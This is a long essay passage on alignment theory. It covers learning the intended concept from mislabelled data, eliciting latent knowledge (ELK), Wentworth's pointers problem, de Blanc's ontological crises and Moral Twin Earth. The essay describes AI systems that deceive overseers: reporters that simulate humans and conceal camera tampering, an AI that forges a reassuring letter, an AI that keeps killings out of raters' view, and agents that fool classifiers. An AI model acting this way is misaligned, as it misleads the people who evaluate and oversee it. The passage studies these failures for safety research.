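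Another reply is that the learner needs a better theory of the mistakes. All 20 are in rooms with gas, and a learner that notices this can specify them in 121 bits instead of 141. If it also notices that the rooms are cold, it needs almost no bits to specify them. Its theory is now that the labels show whether the air is harmless, except when cold makes the meter fail. This predicts the same labels as "what the inspector judges" and requires much the same knowledge of meters, so the labels no longer support one over the other. However, an agent rewarded for matching the record still does better by approving the cold rooms. The reply works only if the trainers have the agent treat the labels as evidence about the air, rather than simply rewarding it for matching them.

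This arithmetic assumes that the learner has a distinct concept of "safe" and chooses it by counting bits. *Goal-concept identification*, a page on Arbital, the wiki with the strawberry example, includes an exchange about the first assumption, in which a sceptical reader doubts that anyone can think clearly about these problems without first specifying what a goal or a concept is. The respondent defines a concept as something that sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, but concedes that a separate goal is harder to identify in a modern network. So the 141 bits measure how strongly the labels favour one concept, not what a particular network will learn.

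### Three ways to teach an AI to build a bridge

Perhaps the trainers could choose examples that rule out the wrong concepts. In 2018 the alignment researcher Abram Demski considered this for an AI meant to learn what counts as building a bridge. His *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes three set-ups, which differ in what the AI's classifier examines and what people give feedback on.

The simplest approach is a classifier that works on observations. It learns to distinguish footage of successful bridge-building from everything else, and the AI then acts to get a positive classification. The AI could do this by playing a film of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The trainers can add negative examples of televisions placed in front of the camera, and this may well stop the AI from using televisions. But they can't think of every trick in advance, particularly if the AI keeps learning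 while the classifier stays fixed. The classifier is then a frozen copy of training correlates, and an increasingly capable AI is searching for inputs that it will classify as positive.

In a more promising set-up, the AI first builds a model of the world by learning to predict its observations, and the classifier takes the states of that model as input. The classifier now rejects the film for the right reason, since the AI's model contains a television but no bridge. If the AI later revises its understanding of physics, it can refit the classifier to the original examples.

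Demski objects that another hypothesis always fits these examples at least as well as the intended one. Under this hypothesis, "building a bridge" means being one of the physical situations that people recorded for this system and labelled as bridge-building. To refute it, the trainers would need a situation that they had labelled as bridge-building but that wasn't bridge-building. They would have to enter that situation as a negative example, but then it would no longer be labelled as bridge-building, and the hypothesis would fit it too.

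In Demski's last set-up, people evaluate the AI's hypotheses, for instance by classifying made-up cases. In one such case, a bridge is built in a world where nobody evaluates bridges. The trainers say this is bridge-building, but under the hypothesis about recorded examples it isn't.

Imaginary cases do rule out concepts that require a labeller to be present in the scene. But the trainer's verdict on an imaginary case is also a label, given after reading a description. The concept "whatever the trainers would call bridge-building after reading the description" fits every verdict they give. That concept differs from the target when a description leaves out something important, so the approach depends heavily on the descriptions. Demski accepts that the AI would have to explain its learned models in terms people can understand, and regards this as a large problem in itself.

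Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI should describe the competing concepts to its trainers and ask which one they meant. The AI can't settle the question by experiment, because pressing the button while the pedestal is empty would produce a positive label.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

People would have better descriptions to judge if the AI reliably told them what it knew. A *latent variable* is a quantity that someone infers from observations but doesn't observe directly, such as whether there is a real diamond behind a camera image. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is Christiano and colleagues' name for the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about such variables.

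The AI in the diamond vault includes a *predictor*, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. Its owners choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some of these plans look good only because someone will have tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The trainers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where people can be confident of the answers.

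Christiano and colleagues make the alternatives precise by supposing that the predictor and the people each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the people have one for where the diamond is. The direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports its location. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. It will report that the diamond is in the room whenever the tampering would fool people.

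Friedl and colleagues give a more practical version, in which an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If it has learned to predict the engineer's labels, it will approve code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

Christiano and colleagues worry less than Yudkowsky about wrong labels. They suggest penalising only answers that a person confidently rejects, training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the disputed answers. If the reporter needs only 10,000 examples, they think it could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. In the plant, the inspector could leave cold rooms unlabelled until someone had fixed the meter. These measures might remove the 141-bit advantage, but that would only restore the tie, which Christiano and colleagues consider the more fundamental problem.

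Labels from better-informed people also fail to distinguish a reporter that reports what happened from one that simulates a human observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that observers would miss, and then label the result correctly. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get this case wrong, but it could get it right by simulating a more careful observer who checked for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could extend what people understand, but a reporter could simulate people with that understanding too. It would still fail to report a trick that depended on something none of them understood.

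### Penalties for simulating people

Because the labels fit the direct translator and the human simulator equally well, Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would make training favour the honest translator. A penalty on complexity seems to do this when the predictor is small, but it favours the simulator when the predictor is large enough. This is because the translator needs a dictionary between two sets of variables, which gets longer as the predictor becomes more complicated, while the simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which stays the same size. A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues thought that suitable training data might overcome it.

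Another idea is to penalise a reporter for using the late stages of the predictor's computation. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the diamond's location, while a simulator usually has to wait for the predicted video. But a robber might first rig the camera to always show the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still uncertain. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. The penalty then favours a reporter that conceals the theft.

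The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters for more variable answers. A simulator can't distinguish two situations with the same video, but it could still vary its answers without becoming more honest. It could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

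Trainers could also try to stop the learner from modelling the labeller. Yudkowsky suspects that the forbidden concept would return in another form, perhaps as a set of very complicated properties of the object on the pedestal that together model how the labeller reacts to it. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and suggests limiting how complex the AI's concept of a strawberry can become once the AI has learned it well enough. Christiano and colleagues add that a reporter barred from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people could still acquire its own.

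These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues have a "builder" propose a training method, and they reject it if a "breaker" can describe a possible case in which it goes wrong. This standard is reasonable for them because they want methods that will still work however capable AI becomes. But it does not show how often an ordinary network would learn to simulate people, and a method they reject might work on many real systems.

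### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Friedl and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem. Suppose the labeller is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method has no bias among agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the labeller. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't apply to a training method that is biased towards the right agents. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its trainers use the same variables, and that each question unambiguously names one variable. So an agent can learn to report the labeller's opinion of whether something is safe even when it is clear which property "safe" refers to.

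*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that treats labels as evidence. It would store "the inspector recorded this room as safe" as an observed fact and "this room is safe" as a separate latent variable that might help explain that record. It could then conclude that the inspector was wrong about the cold rooms because of a faulty meter. Users would ask whether the room is safe, and would not reward the system for agreeing with the inspector.

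It is hard to ensure that the variable called "this room is safe" is about safety. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its wording can't guarantee this and that the wider evidence has to anchor its meaning. They expect facts to be better explanations than opinions, since one fact can explain what many sources say, but they treat this as an assumption to be tested. If every source used the same kind of meter, "what such meters show" would explain their statements as well as the room's actual safety would. Evidence that reaches the system by another route, such as hospital records, would help distinguish the two explanations. Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves ELK, because a system might have beliefs that it can't express in words.

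The Alignment Research Center has moved towards examining why a model makes the predictions it does. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why the diamond appears to be safe, and flagging any case in which it appears safe for a different reason. Normally the camera shows a diamond because one is in front of it. This resembles Putnam's way of teaching "water", since the training cases serve as samples and whatever actually explains them sets the standard for new cases.

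Christiano and colleagues had already applied similar reasoning to a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch. It may be unclear whether this counts as a strawberry, but the reason it has a strawberry's properties will be very different from the reason a strawberry picked from a plant has them, since that plant grew from the seed of an earlier plant.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of solving ELK in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced a return to lead the centre and gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely, and that researchers can find such explanations with manageable resources, to which Christiano gives less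 than even odds. The part of the plan closest to ELK, defining a training objective by the *causes* of what people observe, has received little recent work because the bottleneck is finding any explanations at all.

A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that an explanation of why a model does well in training might leave out a disposition to deceive, if that disposition contributed nothing to its performance. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that its answers to most such questions were much clearer in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting.

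Researchers have tried to extract knowledge that they know a model has. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended this to three families of secret-keeping models and released them as a public benchmark. In 2025, Anthropic tested ways to make deliberately dishonest models honest, and got the best results from variants of general honesty training on unrelated data. In the experiments with planted secrets, the researchers knew the answers and could have explained them to anyone. The hardest cases of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concern facts that nobody can check, where it may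 be impossible to tell from a model's answers whether it is reporting its beliefs or simulating people.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that training a model to admit, when asked, whether its previous answer was true made it more honest in other situations. The researchers then chose very hard questions on which the model was wrong in all 10 trials and gave the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, which suggests that it believed that answer. When they trained it to make admissions that matched the truth but contradicted its belief, most of the wider improvement in honesty disappeared. Training it on admissions that matched its mistaken belief restored much of the improvement. Factually correct labels can therefore fail to teach a model to report what it believes, and trainers who can check only whether labels are factually correct won't know which ones contradict the model's beliefs.

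## The pointers problem: values defined over things the AI may model differently

An AI that honestly reports all its beliefs still can't say whether a room is safe if nothing in its model of the world corresponds to what people mean by "safe". Friedl and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that an agent and its trainers reason with the same variables. But an AI's *ontology*, the set of things and properties into which it divides the world, may differ from its trainers'. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) asks what it would mean for such an AI to serve a person's values.

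### Values about things nobody observes

Wentworth models a person as an agent with a world-model and a utility function. The world-model is a causal network. It has a set of variables, X, with arrows running from causes to effects and never in a loop, and it gives the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Some of the variables are the person's own actions, A, and some are observations, such as the light reaching the eyes. Most are latent variables, because people infer trees, cars and other people's moods from what they see and hear. The utility function, u, assigns a number to each way the variables could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The person chooses the action a that maximises

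E[u(X) | do(A = a)].

E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities in the person's model. The "do" means that the person brings about the action rather than just observing it. For example, seeing strangers open umbrellas is evidence of rain, but deciding to open one's own is not.

Nobody could work out the state of the whole world before acting. Wentworth supposes that a person's model of the world is like a computer program that fills in details only when it needs them, so the person can value the happiness of people they have never thought about. They don't have to calculate their total utility either. If u adds up the happiness of a billion people and a decision affects only one of them, the other terms don't affect the choice.

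The person's utility can differ greatly from their estimate of it. Suppose a friend went missing ten years ago, and u is 1 if the friend is living happily somewhere and 0 otherwise. The person thinks there is a 30% chance that the friend is living happily, so E[u] is 0.3, but they may never find out the value of u. Then a cheerful letter arrives in the friend's handwriting, and the estimate rises to 0.9. If an AI forged the letter, it raised the estimate without changing u.

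Wentworth holds that people care about u, not about the estimate. Many people would refuse the forged letter even if they were guaranteed never to discover the forgery, which suggests that they don't dislike being deceived only because deceptions tend to come out.

An AI can't learn from a person's choices alone whether they care about things in the world or only about what they see and do. For each observation o and action a, let v(o, a) be the average of u under the person's model. A second person who cared only about v would make all the same choices. Here u is the pointer and v is the frozen copy, because v is computed from the first person's present model and would still count letters as good after that person realised how easy they are to forge.

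### Killings that stay out of the news

In Wentworth's main example of confusing the two, an AI shows people pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. People would rank that world very low if they knew, but they can't inspect a whole world and probably won't notice the killings unless the AI already considers them worth showing. Occasionally a picture includes a news broadcast about mass graves, and people rank that world low, so the AI may conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

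One remedy is for people to judge the AI's proposed actions instead of the resulting pictures. This would deal with the forged letter, because nobody's estimate rises when they are told "I will forge a letter from your friend". In Wentworth's terms, the AI would maximise the person's expected utility given the AI's own action. That works if the person can predict what the action will lead to, which takes more thinking than people can do and a more accurate world-model than they have. Their model also has to be able to represent the action. A premodern thinker asked to approve a plan for genetic engineering might have lacked the concepts to understand it.

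In this diagnosis, the AI raised people's estimate of their utility while the utility itself stayed low. Wentworth points out that this assumes the utility has a true value, which the estimate can get wrong.

### Two world-models, neither good enough

For some variables it is hard to say what the true value would be. Consider a factory owner in the early nineteenth century who believes that disease comes from miasma, a poisonous vapour that rises from rotting matter and has a foul smell. The owner wants the workers to breathe air free of miasma and asks a modern AI for help. Wentworth's dilemma follows in a few steps:

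1. The owner's utility function takes variables from the owner's world-model as its inputs, including the amount of miasma in the air.
2. If the AI makes its predictions with the owner's model, the utility function is well defined, but the AI inherits the model's errors. It removes bad smells and ignores carbon monoxide, which has no smell.
3. If the AI uses modern chemistry and biology, it predicts illness far better, but its model has no variable for miasma. The utility function then lacks one of its inputs and gives no answer.

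Better engineering doesn't remove the difficulty, because designers can improve the AI's model but can't choose the model of the person whose values are in question. Wentworth therefore calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" outside that person's model a *type error*, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

The *pointers problem* is to say which functions of which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here. Putnam's theory gives an answer for "water", because the samples people dealt with were nearly all H2O. The answer for "miasma" is less clear. After learning some biology, the person might say that "miasma" had meant whatever makes bad air harmful, which would cover carbon monoxide, or that miasma never existed. There are no samples of ghosts or perpetual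 motion machines to start from, and Wentworth accepts that the problem can't always be solved. But some latent variables clearly do match something. For example, even an alien with a very different world-model could discover that examining one tree teaches you about others.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, one commenter asks why the problem won't solve itself, since an advanced AI will presumably understand English very well. Wentworth answers that an AI rewarded whenever a person presses a button may know perfectly well what that person means by "a fusion power generator" and still hand over a design whose side effects the person will notice only after pressing the button. The commenter replies that this is a problem with the AI's motivation, separate from finding the right variables. Wentworth responds that the variables may well exist inside the AI, but people can't build a training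 signal around them without knowing which ones they are.

Another comment distinguishes two senses of "understanding what I mean". The AI might translate each of a person's concepts into one of its own that applies to the same things in the world, or it might only be very good at predicting and influencing what the person does in response to words. Success at the second doesn't obviously imply success at the first. Language models have become extremely good at the second, which makes the commenter's optimism more plausible than it was in 2020. But a model could predict everything the factory owner would say about miasma without determining which air the owner should want.

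### Moving a goal from an old model to a new one

A single agent runs into the same difficulty when it changes its mind about what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. It can't make plans until it has decided what its goal now means.

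Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid such a crisis, because every new model still has to predict them. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about changes in the world, and any signal is only a proxy for those changes. Such a goal would amount to a frozen copy of a correlate. The agent could also keep its first model forever and express every later discovery in the old terms. Its utility function would then always apply, but the agent would become more and more confused if the old terms were too poor to describe the discoveries.

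De Blanc prefers to translate the utility function. The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states, in which each action changes the state with certain probabilities and each state produces certain observations. A function φ maps each state of the new model to one state of the old model, or to several with different probabilities. The new utility of a state is the probability-weighted average of the old utilities of the states it maps to.

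To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, that runs from the old model to the new one, and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Start with a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, take an action there and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same probabilities as taking the action in the new model directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. If T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the effects of action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are the observations that each model predicts, the agent looks for the maps that minimise

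Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)

plus the same terms with the models exchanged. D measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero when they are identical.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched from ten random starting points, and the best map it found gives the second column below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second of the original four places.

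| New place, from the left | Old place it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old place 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached the end. The places in the middle all look alike, and the translation blurs them. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is roughly true of the old model, where each of the two middle places is translated back to itself about 85% of the time. For the central place of the new corridor, the figure is only 28%. Human values mostly concern things that are more like the middle places than the ends, in that they are hard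 to identify by observation.

De Blanc offered the method as a starting point and called it ad hoc. It is too slow for large models and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. It also always produces a translation, because one pair of maps will have the lowest score even when every pair is bad. For the factory owner, it would return the least bad match for miasma without any warning that there might be no good one.

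### Demski's division, and the case of depression

Abram Demski, whose bridge-building examples showed how labels can fail, thought that readers of Wentworth's post were running several problems together. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates them. In the background is Goodhart's law, which Demski takes to imply that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough for a powerful system to optimise. The problems are:

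- **Amplified values.** People can't evaluate a whole future, so someone has to say what it would mean to evaluate one better than people can. One proposal is to let AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.
- **Compressed pointers.** Nobody can write out human values in full. Designers need a small amount of information that will make a system go and learn the rest.
- **Identifiability.** Choices fit many combinations of values and irrationality. Someone who always picks strawberries might love them and choose well, or hate them and choose as badly as possible. Stuart Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second reading.
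- **Ontology mismatch.** Even a perfect record of someone's values is of no direct use to an AI if the values are about things that its model doesn't contain.
- **Manipulation.** An AI told to satisfy human values might change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski thinks Wentworth was mainly describing ontology mismatch, mixed with some of the difficulty about amplified values. Demski's example of the mismatch is depression, which people usually talk about as one hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Many psychologists think there is no such hidden cause, and that the symptoms cluster because each tends to bring on the others.

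With five symptoms, a network that links every pair needs ten connections. A network that instead links each symptom to one latent variable, "depression", needs only five. The second model is shorter and quicker to use, and if it fits the data about as well, that is reason enough for a brain to adopt it. But anyone who takes the model literally also believes there is a further fact about whether the person *has depression*, which could in principle differ while all the symptoms stayed the same. People come to care about the value of this variable, even though they adopted it for convenience.

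Now suppose that people could understand depression only as a single hidden condition, and that an AI understood all the links between symptoms but had no variable for depression. The AI should be able to help a great deal, since it might see, for example, that treating one patient's insomnia would break the whole cycle of symptoms. But people have asked it to get rid of depression, which isn't in its model. The AI might settle for convincing everyone that depression had been cured, which would be a disaster. It could instead adopt the human model, but that would waste its better understanding.

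Wentworth favours treating the two models as two languages and looking for the most faithful translation between them, as de Blanc's method does. Demski objects that a good translation may not exist, and would want the AI to fail gracefully in that case rather than use the best translation available. Demski also sees no strong reason why the person being helped should want a translation.

### Tracking the truth by the person's own lights

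Demski's proposal starts from that person's point of view. They can't follow the AI's model of depression, but they can watch what the AI does, study its design, and judge whether it is trying to fool them. They may come to believe that the AI usually estimates correctly how depressed someone is. The AI then *tracks* depression in Demski's sense, meaning that in the person's own model, the AI's estimates are robustly correlated with the true value of the latent variable.

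The correlation has to be with the true value, not the person's opinion of it. If the target were agreement with that opinion, the AI could reach it by deceiving the person or repeating what they already thought.

This condition lets people trust an AI's judgement above their own. Suppose someone thinks they recognise depression correctly 70% of the time and the AI does so 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. They should then expect the AI to be right and themselves wrong about 27% of patients (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse for 7% (0.1 × 0.7). So by the person's own estimates, the AI is right in about 79% of their disagreements. An AI that always agreed with them would be right only 70% of the time.

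People already reason this way about experts. Demski imagines a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology who has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better drugs and therapies. Most people would trust this psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed someone was, even if they couldn't follow the theory. People can have a concept of depression without thinking they are the best judge of it.

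The person takes the AI's word about who is depressed, but the person's concept of depression determines what the AI's estimates are about. In the terms Thuns used for human speakers, the person defers epistemically to the AI, and the AI defers semantically to the person. This requires some function of the AI's own variables that the person, given enough evidence about how it works, would accept as a better measure than their own. The AI doesn't need a variable called "depression".

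The weak point is the phrase "according to human beliefs", which Demski uses to say whose standard applies. People trust frauds and astrologers, and an AI might earn their trust without deserving it. Demski admits that what counts as a more accurate estimate is subjective, because a hidden variable may not objectively exist, and people then have to decide what a better model of it would be. The answer is to rely on the standards people would endorse on reflection, rather than the ones they happen to apply. Someone must still work out what those standards are and at which point in a person's reflection they count.

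It is also unclear how to train a system to meet the condition. The inspector in the chemical plant can reward the agent only for matching the inspector's own verdicts, which is the correlation Demski wants to avoid. So the condition is more useful for describing a good outcome than for producing one. Demski adds that an AI might not have to track every variable people care about. It might be enough for people to have good reason to expect its plans to turn out well.

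### What to do for people who care about ghosts

Demski's condition is hardest to apply when the variable corresponds to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. What should an AI do for this person if there are no ghosts?

Doing nothing seems fine, since no ghost is suffering. Demski therefore considers a harder case, a society in which almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors. People there explain why they should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives by saying what the ghosts would want. If they discovered that there are no ghosts, they would lose their stated reason for most of their morality.

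Even this might cause no trouble. People's beliefs presumably include some disposition to carry on in a world without ghosts, and an AI that understood them well could act on it. So Demski adds that the people don't trust that disposition. They would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but from where they stand now they have no confidence that it would be good. They might respond in several ways:

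- They might keep their values and drop only the explanation, so that lying and murder are still wrong.
- They might drop everything they used to explain by ghosts, and keep physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, provided it isn't ceremonial.
- They might try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

An AI that predicted people's first reaction and acted on it would treat their momentary confusion as their considered view. Demski thinks people need philosophical help with how to change their minds, and regards this as the central problem in ontology mismatch.

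Demski had argued along these lines in a reply to Wentworth. A person has no reason to want an AI to combine their utility function with beliefs they don't trust. If the AI thinks the moon is made of blue cheese, its plans may be terrible even with a perfect copy of the person's values. If the person does trust the AI's methods of learning, an AI that started from the person's own prior beliefs would trust those methods too, so starting there would lose nothing. This weakens one side of Wentworth's dilemma, because an AI that starts from someone's prior beliefs can correct them with evidence and needn't keep that person's present errors about the world. Since human beliefs are often irrational, Demski would again use the prior that people endorse on reflection.

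Wentworth agreed that an ideal solution needs this kind of reflection but rejected the suggestion that there is no general method for matching one model's variables to another's. Wentworth expects such a method to be possible if it can sometimes report that it found no match, as it should for ghosts. Wentworth also expects these reports to be rare, on the hypothesis that most human concepts are natural abstractions, patterns that many different learners would find. A method that reports failure would address Demski's complaint about translations that proceed even without a match, but someone would still have to decide how to handle values that involve unmatched concepts such as ghosts.

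### Whether there is anything to point to

Some critics think the problem assumes a mistaken picture of values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's sense of good and bad comes from many separate mechanisms, which evolved at different times, respond to different contexts and focus on different aspects of a situation. No single utility function could sum them up, and most of what people value is implicit.

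This is a good objection to Wentworth's model of a person, but a weaker objection to the pointers problem itself. A mechanism that makes someone protect their children takes "my children" as an input, and that is a latent variable whether or not the mechanism's output feeds into a utility function. Mechanisms that respond directly to sensations, such as pain or a sweet taste, are an exception, because there is nothing behind the sensation for an AI to model differently. Some preferences also leave pairs of options unranked. A committee of utility functions can represent these preferences, with one option counting as better only if all the functions agree, but each function then has the problem Wentworth described.

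Another objection is that losing one variable rarely matters much. A person who stops believing in ghosts usually goes on protecting their family, because most of their motives for doing so never involved ghosts, even if they said otherwise. Demski's society is an extreme case, constructed so that nearly everything depends on one false belief.

However, an AI's model may differ from ours in far more than one place. If it described the world only in terms of particles and fields, its basic things would not include tables, people or happiness. But few people who want a table would stop wanting one after learning that tables aren't fundamental. An AI could work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse, and use the adjusted concepts. This approach seems right for tables, where everyone would accept much the same adjustment. For miasma, and even more for the ancestors'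 ghosts, people might accept several different adjustments.

A more radical objection is that it is a mistake to look for the thing a value points to. Brains make labels without first checking that they refer to anything, so the phrase "human values" may not pick out an object for an AI to find. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the conclusion of a series of posts on Goodhart's law, argues that even complete knowledge of someone's brain might support different inferences about what they want. If so, an AI that learns values should not be built on the intuition that each person has one set of true values, and trying to discover those values is the wrong project.

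Even with "tree", people disagree about whether an acorn, a sprouting seed or a felled trunk counts, and the same person may answer differently on different days. One reply is that a category can be well defined even if its boundaries are blurry. A statistician can give the exact mean and variance of a cluster of measurements, say 3.55 and 2.08, and still be unsure whether a particular point belongs to it. The cluster is real because studying some of its members teaches you about the others. If two people in identical rooms separately point to the same thing when they hear a word, that is further evidence that the word refers to something in the world.

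The reply works better for trees than for values. A cluster is exact only after someone has chosen what to measure, and different choices can produce different clusters, particularly when there are few examples. If the choice is poor for trees, further observation soon reveals this because the predictions are worse. To judge a choice for values, one would first have to say what counts as learning them well, which is hard to do without already relying on some account of what people value.

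## Whether "safe" names a single property

A concept can work as a pointer only if there is something for it to refer to. Samples of water share a hidden nature, which settles whether a new sample is water. Safe rooms may have nothing like that in common. Whether a room is safe depends on whose interests count, which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and chemical analysis of the air can't settle those questions. If nothing else settles them either, there is no single property for an agent's concept of "safe" to refer to.

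Suppose a new gas with no colour or smell leaks into a room in the chemical plant. It injures no one, and people who spend an hour in it feel fine, but for several years afterwards they make perhaps one extra mistake in every 500 decisions. Two toxicologists could agree about everything the gas does to the brain and still disagree about whether the room is safe. The trainers' target was air that will not injure anyone, and the room meets it if those words are read literally. But the trainers chose them with a poisonous gas in mind, and some might say they had meant to exclude this gas too. The trainers knew which property they meant in the case of the haze and had trouble conveying it, whereas here they may not have meant anything definite.

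Suppose each of the three questions has two serious answers. The people who count are either the workers alone or also the neighbours who breathe what the fans blow out. The harms that count are either bodily injuries alone or also lasting effects on the mind. The acceptable chance of harm in a year is either one in 10,000 or one in a million. These answers combine into 2³ = 8 properties, and all eight fit the inspector's 1,000 labels if each room held either clean air or enough poison to fail every standard.

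### Boyd's causal regulation

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that moral words can refer much as "water" does, even though good things have no chemical makeup in common. On this view, a word refers to the property that *causally regulates* it. A property regulates a word if it tends, over time, to make what people say with the word more accurate about that property. The property can be a loose cluster. For example, Boyd thought "good" refers to a group of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, and that tend to support one another.

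"Safe" is partly a moral word, because it depends on which harms matter, and the history of lead fits Boyd's account quite well. In the 1960s, US health officials treated 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood as the level for concern. By 1991 they had lowered it to 10, because studies had linked much smaller amounts to problems with learning. Boyd could say that the harm lead does had gradually corrected people's use of "safe". The gas that dulls judgement would then probably be unsafe too, whatever the trainers had in mind.

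### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked Boyd's theory in the early 1990s with a variant of Putnam's Twin Earth. People on Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" as we do, to judge actions and institutions and to decide what to do. But different properties regulate the words there. In the usual version, consequences regulate "right" on Earth, and duties regulate it on Moral Twin Earth. The argument then runs:

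1. On Boyd's theory, a community's word "right" refers to the property that regulates its use in that community.
2. Different properties regulate "right" on the two planets.
3. So if Boyd's theory is true, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. An Earthling who calls an act "right" and a visitor who denies it can both be speaking the truth, and they don't disagree about morality.
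4. But it is more natural to say that they do disagree about morality.
5. So Boyd's theory is false.

The fourth premise depends on the words having the same function on both planets. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow imagine aliens who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and "permissible" if it involves going to the gym. Few people would think these aliens disagree with us about morality.

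Elliott and Isserow accept that the people in Horgan and Timmons's story probably disagree, but deny that this requires their words to share a meaning. They think disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes. The same could be true of "safe". Suppose bodily injury regulates the word in one plant, while anything that leaves people worse off regulates it in another, and inspectors from the two plants argue about the room with the new gas. After they discover that they use the word differently, one may still want to open the door and the other to keep it shut. On this reply, Boyd can allow that the inspectors' words refer to different properties and that they still disagree.

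Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that the fourth premise describes people's reactions correctly but thinks those reactions are no evidence about meaning. Putnam asks readers to apply their own word to a liquid, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as theirs. Being able to use "elm" doesn't enable a person to tell which words in every possible language mean the same as "elm", and Dowell sees no reason to expect more of people who can use "right".

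She supports this with facts about how children learn words. The average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school and learns many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may know water by taste and feel, while a sighted child by the sea recognises it by looking, and both can talk about it well. Children also learn moral words early, but if competence with "right" included knowing which foreign words match it in meaning, they would need the skills of a linguist working on an unknown language.

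### The astronaut who can't look up the answer

*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu, 2018) avoids Dowell's reply with a story that involves no foreign language or disagreement. You are an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse knows of two nearly identical planets you might have come from. On C-Earth, total happiness regulates moral words, and everyone agrees that it is right to push a man off a bridge so that his body stops a trolley that would kill five people. On D-Earth, treating people as ends in themselves regulates moral words, and everyone agrees that pushing him is wrong.

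Suppose you say that pushing the man is wrong. Investigators then trace your spaceship to C-Earth, so your answer must come from brain damage. Sinhababu expects readers to deny that this settles that pushing him is right. Now suppose you had said that water is H2O and then learned that XYZ regulates the word "water" on your planet. You would accept that water is XYZ. Boyd's theory has to explain why the same sort of discovery settles the question about water but leaves the moral question open.

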